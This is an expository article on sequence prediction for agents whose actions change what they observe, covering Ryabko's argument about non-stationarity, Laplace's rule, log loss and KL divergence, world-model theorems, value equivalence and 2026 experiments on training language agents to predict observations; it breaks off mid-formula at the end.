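# Sequence prediction for agents whose actions change what they observe

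## Predicting a sequence that one's own actions influence

Sequence prediction is the task of assigning probabilities to the next item of a sequence after each new item appears. Weather forecasting, data compression and price forecasting can all take this form. Most of the theory assumes that the forecaster has no influence on what happens. But what a robot, a large trader or a chess player observes next depends partly on what they have just done. The mathematician Daniil Ryabko argued in 2009 and 2010 that this difference affects the choice of prediction method, and that an agent in an unknown environment needs predictors designed for whole classes of possible laws.

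### One cycle of interaction

An *agent* is a system that repeatedly chooses an action and then receives an observation. The *history* is the sequence of actions and observations so far. The *environment* is the rule that gives the probability of the next observation, given the history and the latest action. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. Many authors add a *reward*, a number that the agent receives with each observation and tries to make large over time. The reward can be treated as part of the observation.

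Write $a_k$ for the action and $x_k$ for the observation in cycle $k$, $\pi$ for the policy and $\nu$ for the environment. The probability of a history is then a product in which the two rules take turns, as Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, set it out:

$$P(a_1x_1\ldots a_nx_n)=\pi(a_1)\,\nu(x_1\mid a_1)\,\pi(a_2\mid a_1x_1)\,\nu(x_2\mid a_1x_1a_2)\cdots\pi(a_n\mid a_1x_1\ldots x_{n-1})\,\nu(x_n\mid a_1x_1\ldots x_{n-1}a_n)$$

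Every factor may depend on the whole history before it. Ryabko and Hutter do not assume that the environment has a state that sums up the past, or that its memory is short.

A board game from Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), illustrates the formula. A pebble sits on a ring of 20 cells, numbered 0 to 19. On each turn the agent chooses a direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, and a die decides how many cells the pebble moves. If the agent picks its direction by tossing a fair coin, any particular history of two turns, such as "clockwise, three cells; anticlockwise, five cells", has probability $\frac12\cdot\frac16\cdot\frac12\cdot\frac16=\frac1{144}$. If the agent always goes clockwise, each history with two clockwise moves has probability $1\cdot\frac16\cdot1\cdot\frac16=\frac1{36}$, and every other history has probability zero. The environment contributes the same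 factors of $\frac16$ in both cases, but what the agent observes depends on the direction it chooses. From cell 1, an agent that goes clockwise next sees the pebble on one of cells 2 to 7, while an agent that goes anticlockwise sees it on cell 0 or one of cells 15 to 19.

Current systems still record experience in this form. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) presents past experience to agents in interactive text environments as records of the state observed, the action taken and the result.

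### Passive and reactive environments

An environment is *passive* if the agent's actions have no effect on what it observes. For example, an astronomer who forecasts an eclipse has no effect on the Moon. The actions then drop out of the environment's factors, and $\nu(x_k\mid a_1x_1\ldots x_{k-1}a_k)$ simplifies to $\nu(x_k\mid x_1\ldots x_{k-1})$. Legg's examples are the movement of the planets across the sky and the stock market, provided that the investor is not rich enough to affect prices.

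A problem is passive if the agent's actions do not affect what it will see, even if a great deal depends on those actions. In another of Legg's examples, the agent must guess the successive digits of $\pi$ and earns more for closer guesses. This problem is passive because the guesses affect only the earnings, not the digits. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) similarly defines a passive problem as one in which our actions affect the immediate loss but not the later behaviour of the environment. It counts regression, classification and standard time-series prediction as passive, along with most of the learning theory known at the time. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2020) calls passivity a basic and implicit assumption of sequential prediction.

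A chess opponent is the standard contrast, because the opponent's reply depends on the player's move. An environment that contains the opponent is therefore *reactive*, meaning that what the agent observes depends on its actions. In Legg's chess example, the player has to watch the opponent, infer a strategy and predict likely moves. The player must also use those predictions to choose moves, which can be hard even for someone who knows the opponent's strategy in detail.

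Environments differ in how much of the history affects the next observation. The payout of a slot machine with several levers depends only on the lever just pulled. In the ring game, the next cell depends on the present cell and the chosen direction. A human opponent may remember every earlier game. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) also distinguishes environments by motive. Someone who dictates to a speech recogniser wants it to succeed, while spammers rewrite their emails to get past the filter. Both are reactive environments as defined here, regardless of motive.

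### Processes, predictors and Laplace's rule

A *process* is a probability law over infinite sequences of observations. For example, endless independent tosses of a fair coin form a process. An environment alone does not determine a process, but it does once the agent's policy is fixed, since the product formula then gives a probability to every finite history. Fixing the policy therefore links reactive environments to ordinary sequence prediction.

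In a *stationary* process, the probability of any pattern is the same wherever in the sequence it starts. Formally, for every pattern $b_1\ldots b_n$ and every shift $k$,

$$\mu(x_1\ldots x_n=b_1\ldots b_n)=\mu(x_{1+k}\ldots x_{n+k}=b_1\ldots b_n).$$

Independent tosses of a coin are stationary, whether or not the coin is fair. A process can also be easy to predict without being stationary. For example, a sequence that is certain to run A, B, A, B and so on is not stationary, because A has probability one at the first place and zero at the second. If a fair coin decides which letter comes first, the process becomes stationary.

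A *predictor* is a rule that gives probabilities for the next observation after every history. Multiplying these probabilities along a sequence gives the probability of the whole sequence, so a predictor is itself a process. Ryabko emphasizes that the predictor and the mechanism behind the data are the same kind of mathematical object, so one can compare them directly.

No predictor has an error that goes to zero on every process. The designer therefore has to choose a *class of processes*, the set of laws considered as possible sources of the data, and look for a predictor that succeeds on every member. The problem is in the *realizable case* when the true process belongs to the class.

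The oldest example is due to Laplace. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if it has risen every day for five thousand years. His class contained the processes in which the event has the same unknown probability every day, independently of the other days. If the event has happened $k$ times in $n$ trials, his rule gives it the probability

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

on the next trial. Five thousand years are about 1,826,250 days, so the rule puts tomorrow's sunrise at 1,826,251/1,826,252 and leaves a chance of roughly one in 1.8 million that the sun stays down. For any process in Laplace's class, the rule's probabilities converge to the true ones. Sunrises are plainly not independent trials, and Ryabko remarks that forecasters still use assumptions as wrong as this one, often because they make a rapid convergence easy to prove.

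### Three ways to measure the error

*Log loss* scores a single forecast as minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, measured in bits when the base is 2. If a coin lands heads with probability 3/4, a predictor that always assigns probability 1/2 to each side loses 1 bit per toss, whichever side comes up. A predictor that uses the true probabilities loses 0.415 bits on heads and 2 bits on tails. Its average loss is 0.811 bits per toss, which is still above zero because the coin is random.

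*KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) removes that unavoidable part. It is the expected extra log loss of a predictor over one that knows the true probabilities; for the coin, 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits per toss. Over $n$ observations from a process $\mu$, the total for a predictor $\rho$ is

$$L_n(\mu,\rho)=\mathbf{E}_\mu\log\frac{\mu(x_1\ldots x_n)}{\rho(x_1\ldots x_n)}.$$

Here $\mathbf{E}_\mu$ is the average over sequences that $\mu$ generates. The usual requirement is that the average loss $L_n/n$ goes to zero, which still allows the predictor to keep making errors.

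Laplace's rule meets this requirement. It gives a particular sequence with $k$ heads in $n$ tosses the probability $k!(n-k)!/(n+1)!$. *On Sequence Prediction for Arbitrary Measures* (Ryabko and Hutter, 2006) shows that the true probability is never more than $n+1$ times as large, whatever the coin's bias. The total extra loss is therefore at most $\log_2(n+1)$ bits, which over a thousand tosses is less than 10 bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit per toss. The loss reaches this maximum when the event is certain to happen every time. For example, if the sun was always certain to rise, the rule's total extra loss over five thousand years of daily predictions is about 21 bits.

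*Total variation* asks for far more. It is the largest gap between true and predicted probability over all future events, however distant:

$$v(\mu,\rho,x_1\ldots x_n)=\sup_A\,\bigl|\mu(A\mid x_1\ldots x_n)-\rho(A\mid x_1\ldots x_n)\bigr|.$$

For the next toss alone, the predictor that gives heads probability 1/2 is off by 0.25. But $A$ can also be an event about the whole future, such as "the share of heads converges to 3/4". That event has probability one under the true coin and zero under the predictor, so the total variation is 1, its maximum.

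Laplace's rule does no better by this measure, however many tosses it is given. After a million tosses its forecasts will be very close to 3/4, but it still spreads its probability over a continuous range of possible biases and gives each exact value probability zero. No other predictor can succeed for every coin either. Each bias has its own event of this kind, no two of these events overlap, and a predictor can give positive probability to only countably many of them. Ryabko concludes that total variation is too strong for most practical purposes and works mainly with KL divergence. The choice between them affects which classes of processes count as predictable.

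### Ryabko's argument

Ryabko and Hutter gave an early version of the argument in the 2006 paper. They wanted to extend sequence prediction to problems in which outcomes may depend on the predictor's actions. They observed that the stationarity assumption does not seem to apply to such problems, but that the Markov assumption, under which only the recent past matters, often does. The full argument has three steps and appears in Ryabko's *Characterizing predictable classes of processes* (2009) and, in the same words, in *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes* (2010).

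1. To find the best behaviour in an unknown environment, an agent must at the very least be able to predict how the relevant parts of that environment will behave.
2. The environment's response may depend on the agent's actions, so for an agent that explores, the response is "necessarily non-stationary".
3. The agent therefore cannot readily use methods developed for stationary environments, and its designer has to find predictors for the classes of processes that can arise as responses.

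According to the opening step, an agent must predict what is relevant in order to act well. A chess player, for example, needs to predict the opponent's replies but not the weather outside. The next section discusses what is relevant and whether an agent could act well without explicitly forecasting it.

An agent's actions can make its observations non-stationary even when the environment's rule stays fixed. Suppose that an environment returns a 1 with probability 0.9 after action A and with probability 0.2 after action B, and that the agent takes A for a hundred cycles and then switches to B. The probability of a 1 is 0.9 in cycle 1 and 0.2 in cycle 101, whereas in a stationary process it would be the same in both cycles. Laplace's rule, applied to the observations alone, would have counted about 90 ones and would forecast a 1 in cycle 101 with probability 91/102, or 0.89, instead of 0.2.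 Exploration matters here because an agent that always took A would produce a stationary sequence. One obvious repair is to apply Laplace's rule with separate counts for each action and each previous observation, as Poland and Hutter do in their work on repeated games, but how much such methods help has to be tested case by case.

The designer's problem therefore involves a set of laws rather than a single law. In the example, a designer who does not know the probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, or when the agent will switch, has to allow for every pair of probabilities combined with every schedule of switching. This class is much larger than Laplace's, and real environments, with longer memories and more actions, produce even larger classes. Ryabko asks, in general, for which classes a predictor exists and what form it takes. His answer to the second question involves mixtures, which are weighted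 sums of processes and are discussed in a later section.

In both papers the argument serves as motivation. It appears in the introduction with a second reason for studying arbitrary classes, which is that data compression, market analysis and bioinformatics each need their own prediction methods. The theorems in both papers concern sequences without actions, and none depends on the argument. At the end of the 2010 paper, Ryabko poses the reactive case as a wider problem, which is to construct a learner that does as well as possible, in the long run, in each of a given set of environments that respond to it. In the book, ten years later, Ryabko still lists this problem among the directions beyond sequence prediction and points to two difficulties that a passive forecaster never meets. Some actions may do damage that the agent can never undo, and the agent sees only the consequences of the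 actions it took.

The sections below first examine the claim that acting well requires prediction, then how an agent's own actions affect the data, and finally what a designer must build.

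## Deciding what the agent has to predict

Ryabko's argument starts from the claim that an agent must predict the relevant parts of an unknown environment to find good behaviour in it. Yet many agents act well without an explicit predictor. A designer therefore needs to know whether prediction is necessary and, if so, how much of the environment it has to cover.

### Acting without a model

The best-known case against internal models comes from robotics. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes mobile robots that moved around ordinary offices without supervision. Each robot ran several activities in parallel, and each activity connected sensors directly to motors and communicated little with the others. One activity might steer away from obstacles while another headed for a distant doorway. Such a robot needs no map of the chairs in a room, because its sensors detect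 a chair when the robot gets close to it. A later review of the paper's history, *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, quotes Brooks as saying that critics often took him to reject representation altogether. It also quotes his account of the orthodox view at the time, that a machine needs an objective model in which it identifies and tracks every separate thing.

Similarly, *model-free* reinforcement learning uses rewards to improve a policy without learning what each action leads to. In the environment from the previous section, action A returned a 1 with probability 0.9 and action B with probability 0.2. If each 1 is a reward, an agent can track the average reward for each action and take the action with the higher average. In longer tasks, it averages the total reward that followed each action in each situation.

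These averages are forecasts, but only of reward. A delivery robot that has learned the expected total reward of each turn on the way to room 5 can get there without being able to predict anything else about the building. If someone then sends it to room 8, those totals are of no use. The case for a fuller model is therefore strongest for agents with many goals.

### Reading a model off a general agent

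*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that anyone who can query a sufficiently general agent's policy can work out an approximate world model from its choices, whatever the agent's design or training. A *world model* here is a learned predictor of the next state, given the present state and a possible action.

The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always observes the current one. The probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$ depends only on $s$, $s'$ and $a$, and does not change over time. Every state is reachable from every other, so the agent can recover from any action. Richens and colleagues call this environment stationary, meaning that these transition probabilities are fixed, not that the observations form a stationary process.

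A goal is a chain of conditions, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, and at the next step have the light on". The number of conditions in the chain is the goal's *depth*. A goal can also be several alternative chains joined by "or". The agent chooses its actions based on the goal and the history. Its competence has two parameters, $n$ and $\delta$. For every goal of depth up to $n$, its probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible policy. With $\delta=0.5$, for example, it succeeds at least half as often as the best policy.

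The proof extracts a probability from the agent's choice between two alternatives. Suppose that a door opens on 30% of a robot's pushes, and that an outsider who does not know this figure can set the robot goals and watch its first action. The outsider sets this either-or goal:

- turn left, and then have the door open at most $k$ times in ten pushes; or
- turn right, and then have the door open more than $k$ times in ten pushes.

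The turn doesn't affect the door and only shows which alternative the robot is pursuing. The robot can always return to the door for another push, so its chance of success depends only on how often the door opens. For $k=2$, the left alternative succeeds with probability 0.38 and the right one with probability 0.62, so the best policy turns right. For $k=3$, the probabilities are 0.65 and 0.35, so the best policy turns left. The outsider raises $k$ from zero, sees the robot switch from right to left at $k=3$, and estimates the door's probability of opening as 3/10. In general, the best policy switches at the median number of openings, which differs from the mean by at most one.

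A less competent robot may switch at the wrong point, but not far from the right one. With $\delta=0.5$, it may choose an alternative only if that alternative is at least half as likely to succeed as the other. It must then switch at 2, 3 or 4, and the outsider's estimate lies between 0.2 and 0.4.

Goals with more pushes give better estimates. A goal with $N$ pushes has depth $n=2N+1$, because the robot must first turn and then, for each push, both reach the door and obtain the right result. The error of the estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

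$$\bigl|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\bigr|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with probability 0.5 and goals of depth 101, which allow 50 attempts, the error bound is 0.07 for a perfect agent and 0.10 for an agent with $\delta=0.5$. At depth 1,001, the bound for the second agent falls to 0.03. So even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if its guarantee extends to long enough goals.

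Rare events are an exception. For a transition with probability 0.01, the error bound for a perfect agent at depth 101 is 0.014, which exceeds the probability itself. As Richens and colleagues point out, such an agent may never have learned the transition. An agent's success at ordinary goals therefore doesn't show that it has learned how likely a rare accident is.

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent never randomizes. A robot that tossed a fair coin between left and right would succeed half the time, whatever the door's probability, which is at least half as often as any policy could. With $\delta=0.5$, its choices therefore need not reveal anything about the door. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that randomizing cannot hide this information for any $\delta$ below one half. The resulting bound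 is looser, about 0.11 instead of 0.07 for a perfect agent with 50 attempts at a transition of probability 0.5. Cifuentes also extends the theorem to some environments that the agent sees only in part.

### Where the theorem stops

Agents need a model to pursue goals with several steps, but not to pursue only immediate outcomes. If the goal is to obtain a 1 on the next step, an agent in the two-action environment needs to know only that A is better than B. It would make the same choice if the probabilities were 0.3 and 0.1 instead of 0.9 and 0.2. Richens and colleagues prove that no bound on any single transition probability can be inferred from the choices of an agent with one-step goals, even if the agent is perfect.

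They also tried their method on agents that do not meet the theorem's conditions. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on records of random behaviour in it, varying the length of the records between agents. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average. The mean error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the greatest depth at which the agent's average shortfall from the best policy stayed within 4%. The method may therefore work on agents that fail at some goals, but the test environment was very small. The outsider needs a separate series of goals for every transition, so an environment with millions of states would require a huge number of goals.

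Brooks's robots do not contradict the theorem, because they had a small set of built-in activities and did not have to accept arbitrary goals. The theorem also places the model in the policy as a whole, meaning the full table of which action the agent would take for each goal and history. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent uses the model to plan. An agent could satisfy the theorem without the kind of separate component for storing predictions that Brooks thought unnecessary.

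The theorem means that a designer who uses model-free training can avoid writing a predictor, but the agent must still learn the information a predictor would hold. Training a general agent is therefore at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment. For agents with many multi-step goals, this supports the first step of Ryabko's argument. However, the original theorem covers only environments with a fixed rule and no hidden memory, while Ryabko considers environments that may respond to the entire history, such as a chess opponent who remembers earlier games.

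### Which parts of the future are relevant

The agent in the theorem has to learn every common transition because its goals involve every transition. An agent with a narrower task needs to learn less. A feature of the future is relevant to that agent if a different forecast of the feature could change which action it ranks highest.

Suppose the robot needs 2 minutes to reach its destination if the door opens, and 12 minutes if the door jams and it has to turn back. Another route always takes 8 minutes. If the door opens with probability $p$, trying it takes $12-10p$ minutes on average, which is faster than the other route only if $p$ is above 0.4. The true probability is 0.3, so the robot should take the other route. A forecast of 0.45 is closer to the true probability than a forecast of 0.1, but only the forecast of 0.1 leads to the right choice. The colour of the corridor walls does not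 affect the choice, so the robot gains nothing by predicting it.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a definition. Planning methods use a function $v$ that gives each state a value, usually the total reward that the agent can expect from there on. They improve it by looking one step ahead:

$$(\mathcal T_\pi v)(s)=\mathbf E\,\bigl[\,r(s,A)+\gamma\,v(S')\,\bigr].$$

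Here $A$ is the action that the policy $\pi$ chooses in state $s$, $r$ is the expected reward, $S'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of value functions if the formula gives the same result with either model for every policy and function in those sets.

For example, suppose that an action takes the robot to a lit corridor with probability 0.4, to a dark corridor with probability 0.4 and to a dead end with probability 0.2. Both corridors have value 10 and the dead end has value 0, so the expected value of the next state is 8. A model that gives the lit corridor probability 0.8 and the dark one probability 0 also gives an expected value of 8. This model is wrong about the lighting but just as good for planning. If a later task requires a camera and the dark corridor's value drops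 to 5, the true expected value becomes 6, while the model still gives 8.

Grimm and colleagues prove the general rule behind this example. Adding policies or value functions never enlarges the set of equivalent models, and adding enough of them leaves only the true model. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 1,900 transition probabilities that can vary freely. Five suitably independent policies and ten independent value functions leave at most 1,000 degrees of freedom, and raising the number of value functions to twenty leaves none. Richens and colleagues similarly show that a wide enough range of goals determines the whole model. The designer therefore has to settle which tasks the agent will face before deciding what it can safely ignore, and has to revisit that decision whenever the tasks change.

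Ordinary training doesn't make this distinction. It selects the model with the lowest log loss on the observed transitions, and every detail of an observation counts towards that loss. With unlimited capacity this does no harm, because the true model is also the best one for planning. But Grimm and colleagues show that when the class of models is too small to contain the true one, the model with the lowest log loss may be unsuitable for planning, even if another model in the class would allow perfect planning. The follow-up paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), also warns that standard methods may model irrelevant aspects of the environment.

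Irrelevant details can take up much of a predictor's effort. Suppose each page of a web shop displays a random eight-digit reference number and a word that tells whether the item is in stock. Training can't reduce the average log loss on the number below 26.6 bits. A predictor that gives each stock status probability one half loses only 1 bit on the word, yet only the word matters to a buyer.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, found this problem in text environments, where observations contain identifiers, product names and random strings. Under log loss, these unpredictable fragments made up a disproportionate share of the training signal. Lu and colleagues replaced the penalty $-\log p$ with $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the piece of text that appeared, and dropped the penalty wherever $p$ was already high. For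 a fragment with $p=0.01$, this reduces the strength of the correction from 0.99 to about 0.01. When they added this form of prediction to the reward-based training of a language model with 7 billion parameters, its success rate rose from 77.6% to 80.6% on simulated household tasks and from 66.5% to 70.5% on a simulated web shop.

The idea had already worked in practice before Grimm and colleagues named it value equivalence. MuZero, a DeepMind system that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, plans with a learned model that predicts rewards, values and promising moves, and it is never trained to reproduce the board or the screen. Grimm and colleagues offer value equivalence as an explanation of why MuZero and several earlier systems work. Recent surveys take a similar view. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes that a world model need not capture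 every aspect of its environment, and *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) proposes judging such models by both their accuracy and how useful their feedback is to the agent. A later section covers the related problem of predicting the structured part of an otherwise unstructured sequence.

### Does training in prediction improve action?

Even if every capable agent contains a model, training an agent to predict may not make it capable. Several research groups tested whether it does in 2026, using language models that act as agents by reading a text observation and writing an action in reply. The researchers usually trained the model to predict the next observation, then checked whether it completed more tasks. An improvement is hard to interpret because any further training may change the model in other ways.

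In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) separated these effects by giving some models the wrong answers. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model by 2026 standards, and ALFWorld, a text environment with household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in the bin. During training, the model predicted the next observation and earned a reward of 1 if its prediction was similar enough to a target text. For one version of the model, the target was the true next observation, and for another it was a mismatched one, a real observation from elsewhere in the data. A third version received its rewards at random, as if by coin toss. None of the three was rewarded for completing household tasks.

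Che and colleagues then gave each model 64 attempts at every task. A separate language model judged each model's predictions on 1,200 transitions that were not in the training data. In the main test, the prompt listed the actions available at each step. A harder test removed the list, so the model had to write a valid action without it.

| Training | Correct predictions | Single-attempt success, actions listed | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts, actions listed | Single-attempt success, no list |
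|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| True targets | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% | 9.0% |
| Mismatched targets | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% | 14.5% |
| Random rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% | 14.3% |

With listed actions, true targets more than tripled single-attempt success. But random rewards produced nearly three quarters of that gain, and mismatched targets produced almost nine tenths of it while making the predictions much worse. True targets beat mismatched ones by 2.7 percentage points and random rewards by 6.9. Without listed actions, the model with true targets did worst of the three.

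Much of the improvement seems to come from more basic skills. The untrained model failed to carry out any action on 63% of its steps, often because the environment could not execute what it wrote, and it spent a quarter of its steps in loops. All three kinds of training brought failed steps below 20% and loops below 4%. The trained models also compared alternative actions more often before choosing.

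However, the rewards were not entirely interchangeable. When Che and colleagues shuffled the scores among several predictions for the same situation, single-attempt success fell by 8.9 points with true targets and by 2.8 points with mismatched ones. Although the model with mismatched targets acted less successfully after the shuffling, 49.6% of its predictions were correct, compared with 27.3% without shuffling.

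Other checks gave similar results. When Che and colleagues trained the model to imitate a teacher that had seen the target, it succeeded on a single attempt 29.3% of the time with true targets and 26.7% with mismatched ones. In ScienceWorld, a text environment with science tasks, true targets raised correct predictions from 37% to 72%, but single-attempt success rose only from 0.7% to 1.7%. Success rates this low are weak evidence about the value of prediction.

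The results do not conflict with Richens and colleagues' theorem, which applies to agents that are competent at a wide range of goals. The best of these models failed at most attempts within one family of tasks. The theorem also concerns the information in an agent's choice of actions, whereas Che and colleagues scored the predictions that the language model wrote down. In one recorded case, a model trained on mismatched targets wrote that the microwave would not heat the apple, then used the microwave anyway and completed the task. A comparison at 710 points in the household tasks also found that the models with true and mismatched targets differed greatly in how strongly they favoured the true next observation, but mostly chose similar actions after reasoning.

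A larger experiment gives more encouraging evidence for prediction. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) trained a model with 35 billion parameters to predict what terminals, search engines and other software tools would return. The model made only single predictions during training and never acted. It then improved on all seven agent benchmarks in the study without further training. Success on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 33.3% to 39.6%, and the score on BFCL v4, a test of tool use outside the training domains, rose from 62.3 to 71.3.

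The Qwen Team also looked for predictions in the model's reasoning during the command-line tasks. The share that were correct rose from 69.9% before the training to 78.3% after it. This counts only the steps where the model wrote an explicit prediction, and the training may have changed which steps those were. In one example, the model had to repair a mail server that was rejecting messages. Before the training, it predicted that the server would choose a delivery route before checking the recipient, and it kept changing the routing until the task timed out. After the training, it predicted the correct order, changed the list of valid recipients and succeeded. This prediction was relevant in the sense defined above, because the repair to try first depended on it.

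*Qwen-AgentWorld* shows that prediction and task performance can improve together in a fairly strong model, and the mail server illustrates how one could cause the other. But the study includes no version trained on mismatched targets, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from correct information about the environment. Che and colleagues made this comparison, but with a weak model that had a great deal to gain from just writing valid actions. The Qwen Team's model already solved 64% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified before the training, so it probably had fewer such basic errors to correct, and correct predictions may account for more of its improvement. Testing this would require repeating the Qwen Team's training with mismatched targets. Designers who add prediction to an agent's training can run the same comparison.

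## Testing whether a stationary predictor is enough

Once a designer has decided what to predict, the easiest option is a method made for stationary processes. Such methods have known guarantees, and the simplest only count past observations. Ryabko's argument implies that an agent that explores cannot readily use them. This is often but not always true, and the designer can do much of the work of checking whether it holds on recorded data before trying a more complex method.

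### A lever and a light

The two-action environment from the earlier sections can be pictured as a lever and a light. The light comes on with probability 0.9 if the agent pulls the lever and 0.2 if it does not, regardless of what happened earlier. For the first 100 steps, the agent tosses a fair coin each time to decide whether to pull. After that, it always pulls.

While the agent tosses its coin, the light comes on with probability 0.55 at each step, independently of the other steps. This is a stationary process, and it belongs to Laplace's class. If the light comes on 55 times, Laplace's rule, applied to the lights alone, gives it probability 56/102 on the next step, or about 0.55. But the agent now starts to pull every time, and the true probability jumps to 0.9. Compared with the true probability, the forecast costs an extra

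$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.55}+0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.45}\approx0.42$$

bits a step. The cost shrinks as new observations enter the count, to about 0.14 bits after 100 pulls and less than 0.01 after 1,000.

The rule's other fault is that it gives the same forecast for both actions, and more data does not fix this. After the coin tosses it gives 0.55 whether or not the agent pulls the lever, and after 1,000 further pulls it gives about 0.87 either way. It therefore never helps an agent decide whether to pull. The fault is present even while the stream is stationary. During the coin tossing, a forecaster who knows the probabilities and sees the action loses 0.60 bits a step on average, while one who sees only the lights loses at least 0.99.

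Now suppose the agent alternates between pulling the lever and leaving it alone in blocks of doubling length: one pull, two steps without pulling, four pulls, eight steps without, and so on. At the end of a long block of pulls, about two thirds of the steps so far have been pulls, so the light has come on in about $\frac23\cdot0.9+\frac13\cdot0.2=0.67$ of all steps. At the end of the next block, only a third have been pulls, and the share of lights is about 0.43. Each block is longer than all the earlier ones together, so the share keeps swinging between these two values and the estimate from Laplace's rule never converges. The rule's extra loss is about 0.7 bits a step at the start of each block and still around 0.2 at the end, so its average extra loss never goes to zero.

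Even so, this stream is easy to predict. The agent changes its action only 19 times in the first million steps. Over the last 20 steps, the light comes on about 18 times if the agent has been pulling and about 4 times if it has not. A forecaster who looks at those 20 steps will mistake one kind of block for the other only about once in 10,000 times, except just after a change. A stationary predictor with a longer memory than Laplace's rule can therefore do well here on average, even though the stream is not stationary and the predictor would give the same forecast whichever action the agent took next.

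### Three kinds of change

In the examples so far, the response rule stayed fixed and only the agent's mix of actions changed. People also call two other situations "non-stationary", and these need different remedies.

In one of them, the response rule drifts. For example, damp air might corrode the lever's contacts, so that the chance of a light after a pull falls from 0.9 to 0.8 over a year. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, describe this case as a sequence of decision processes, one for each moment, that differ in something relevant to the decision, such as the transition probabilities, the reward or what the agent can observe. They point out that old evidence can become misleading after a change and useful again if the earlier conditions return. Discarding old data is therefore not always the right response to drift.

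In the other situation, the response depends on the whole past. Suppose every pull wears the lever a little, so that the chance of a light after $m$ earlier pulls is $0.9\times0.999^m$, or about 0.81 after 100 pulls. The rule is fixed, since the same history always gives the same probability. But someone who looks only at the latest action can't distinguish this wear from corrosion.

The difference matters because the agent can control wear but not corrosion. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) calls change from outside *passive* and change caused by the agent's earlier actions *active*. In the paper's example, a robot does a daily task by walking, for a reward of 8, or by running, for a reward of 10. Running damages the motors, which reduces later rewards for both. Suppose each run cuts them by 1%. Running still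 earns more than walking on any given day, so a method that attributes the decline to outside causes will run every day. From day 24 the robot earns less per day than one that has only walked, and by day 48 it has earned less in total.

It can be hard to tell from logged data why rewards fall. If the robot mostly ran while the data was collected, the recorded rewards for walking fall too. Extending that trend would forecast the rewards of walking for a robot that keeps running, but the designer wants to know what happens if it walks. Chandak and colleagues address this by assuming that performance can change but always follows the same rule, so the next day's performance depends in a fixed way on today's performance and policy. This replaces the assumption that performance is stationary with the assumption that the rule is stationary, which can also be false.

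### Does exploration rule out stationarity?

Ryabko's phrase "necessarily non-stationary for explorative agents" is too strong if taken literally. The agent that tosses a coin to choose what to do at the lever explores both actions forever, but its observations are stationary from the first step.

The same can happen in larger environments. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) considers environments with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities. If the agent chooses each action with fixed probabilities that depend only on the present state, the states form a Markov chain. If the chain also ends up in the same set of states wherever it starts, and is not locked into a cycle, the probabilities of the states converge at a geometric rate to one stationary distribution.

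The ring game meets these conditions if the player picks the direction by tossing a coin. From cell 1 the pebble can reach only 12 of the 20 cells on the first turn. After ten turns every cell has probability 5.00%, and the stream is effectively stationary from then on.

Other environments do not meet these conditions. Baumann and colleagues mention a robot that might be deployed in either a small town or a big city, two sets of states with no route between them, and another whose task is to cover as much distance as possible, so the distance keeps growing. A third example is a delivery robot with a 1% chance on each trip of meeting someone who destroys it. Its stream eventually becomes stationary, but only because nothing happens after the robot is destroyed.

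Unlike the coin tosser, a learning agent makes choices that depend on what it has seen. Suppose the lever agent comes to prefer pulling, and at step $t$ leaves the lever alone with probability $1/\sqrt t$. The chance of a light is then 0.55 at step 4, 0.83 at step 100 and 0.893 at step 10,000. The agent never stops exploring, and its stream is never exactly stationary, but the stream gets close enough to a stationary one that the average extra loss of Laplace's rule goes to zero.

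Ryabko's claim is therefore strongest for agents whose behaviour is still changing a lot or never settles, as with the doubling blocks. This still covers most of the cases a designer cares about, because an agent most needs good forecasts while it is working out what to do, and that is when its behaviour changes fastest.

### Conditioning on the latest action

Keeping a separate count for each action, as in Poland and Hutter's method, is enough for the original lever. After 100 coin tosses the agent will have pulled about 50 times and seen the light after about 45 of those pulls, so Laplace's rule gives a light a probability of 46/52, or 0.88, after a pull, and 11/52, or 0.21, when the agent leaves the lever alone. When the agent then switches to pulling every time, the forecast loses about 0.002 extra bits a step instead of 0.42.

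The earlier bound for Laplace's rule applies to each count. After $n_1$ pulls and $n_0$ steps without a pull, the total extra loss is at most

$$\log_2(n_1+1)+\log_2(n_0+1)$$

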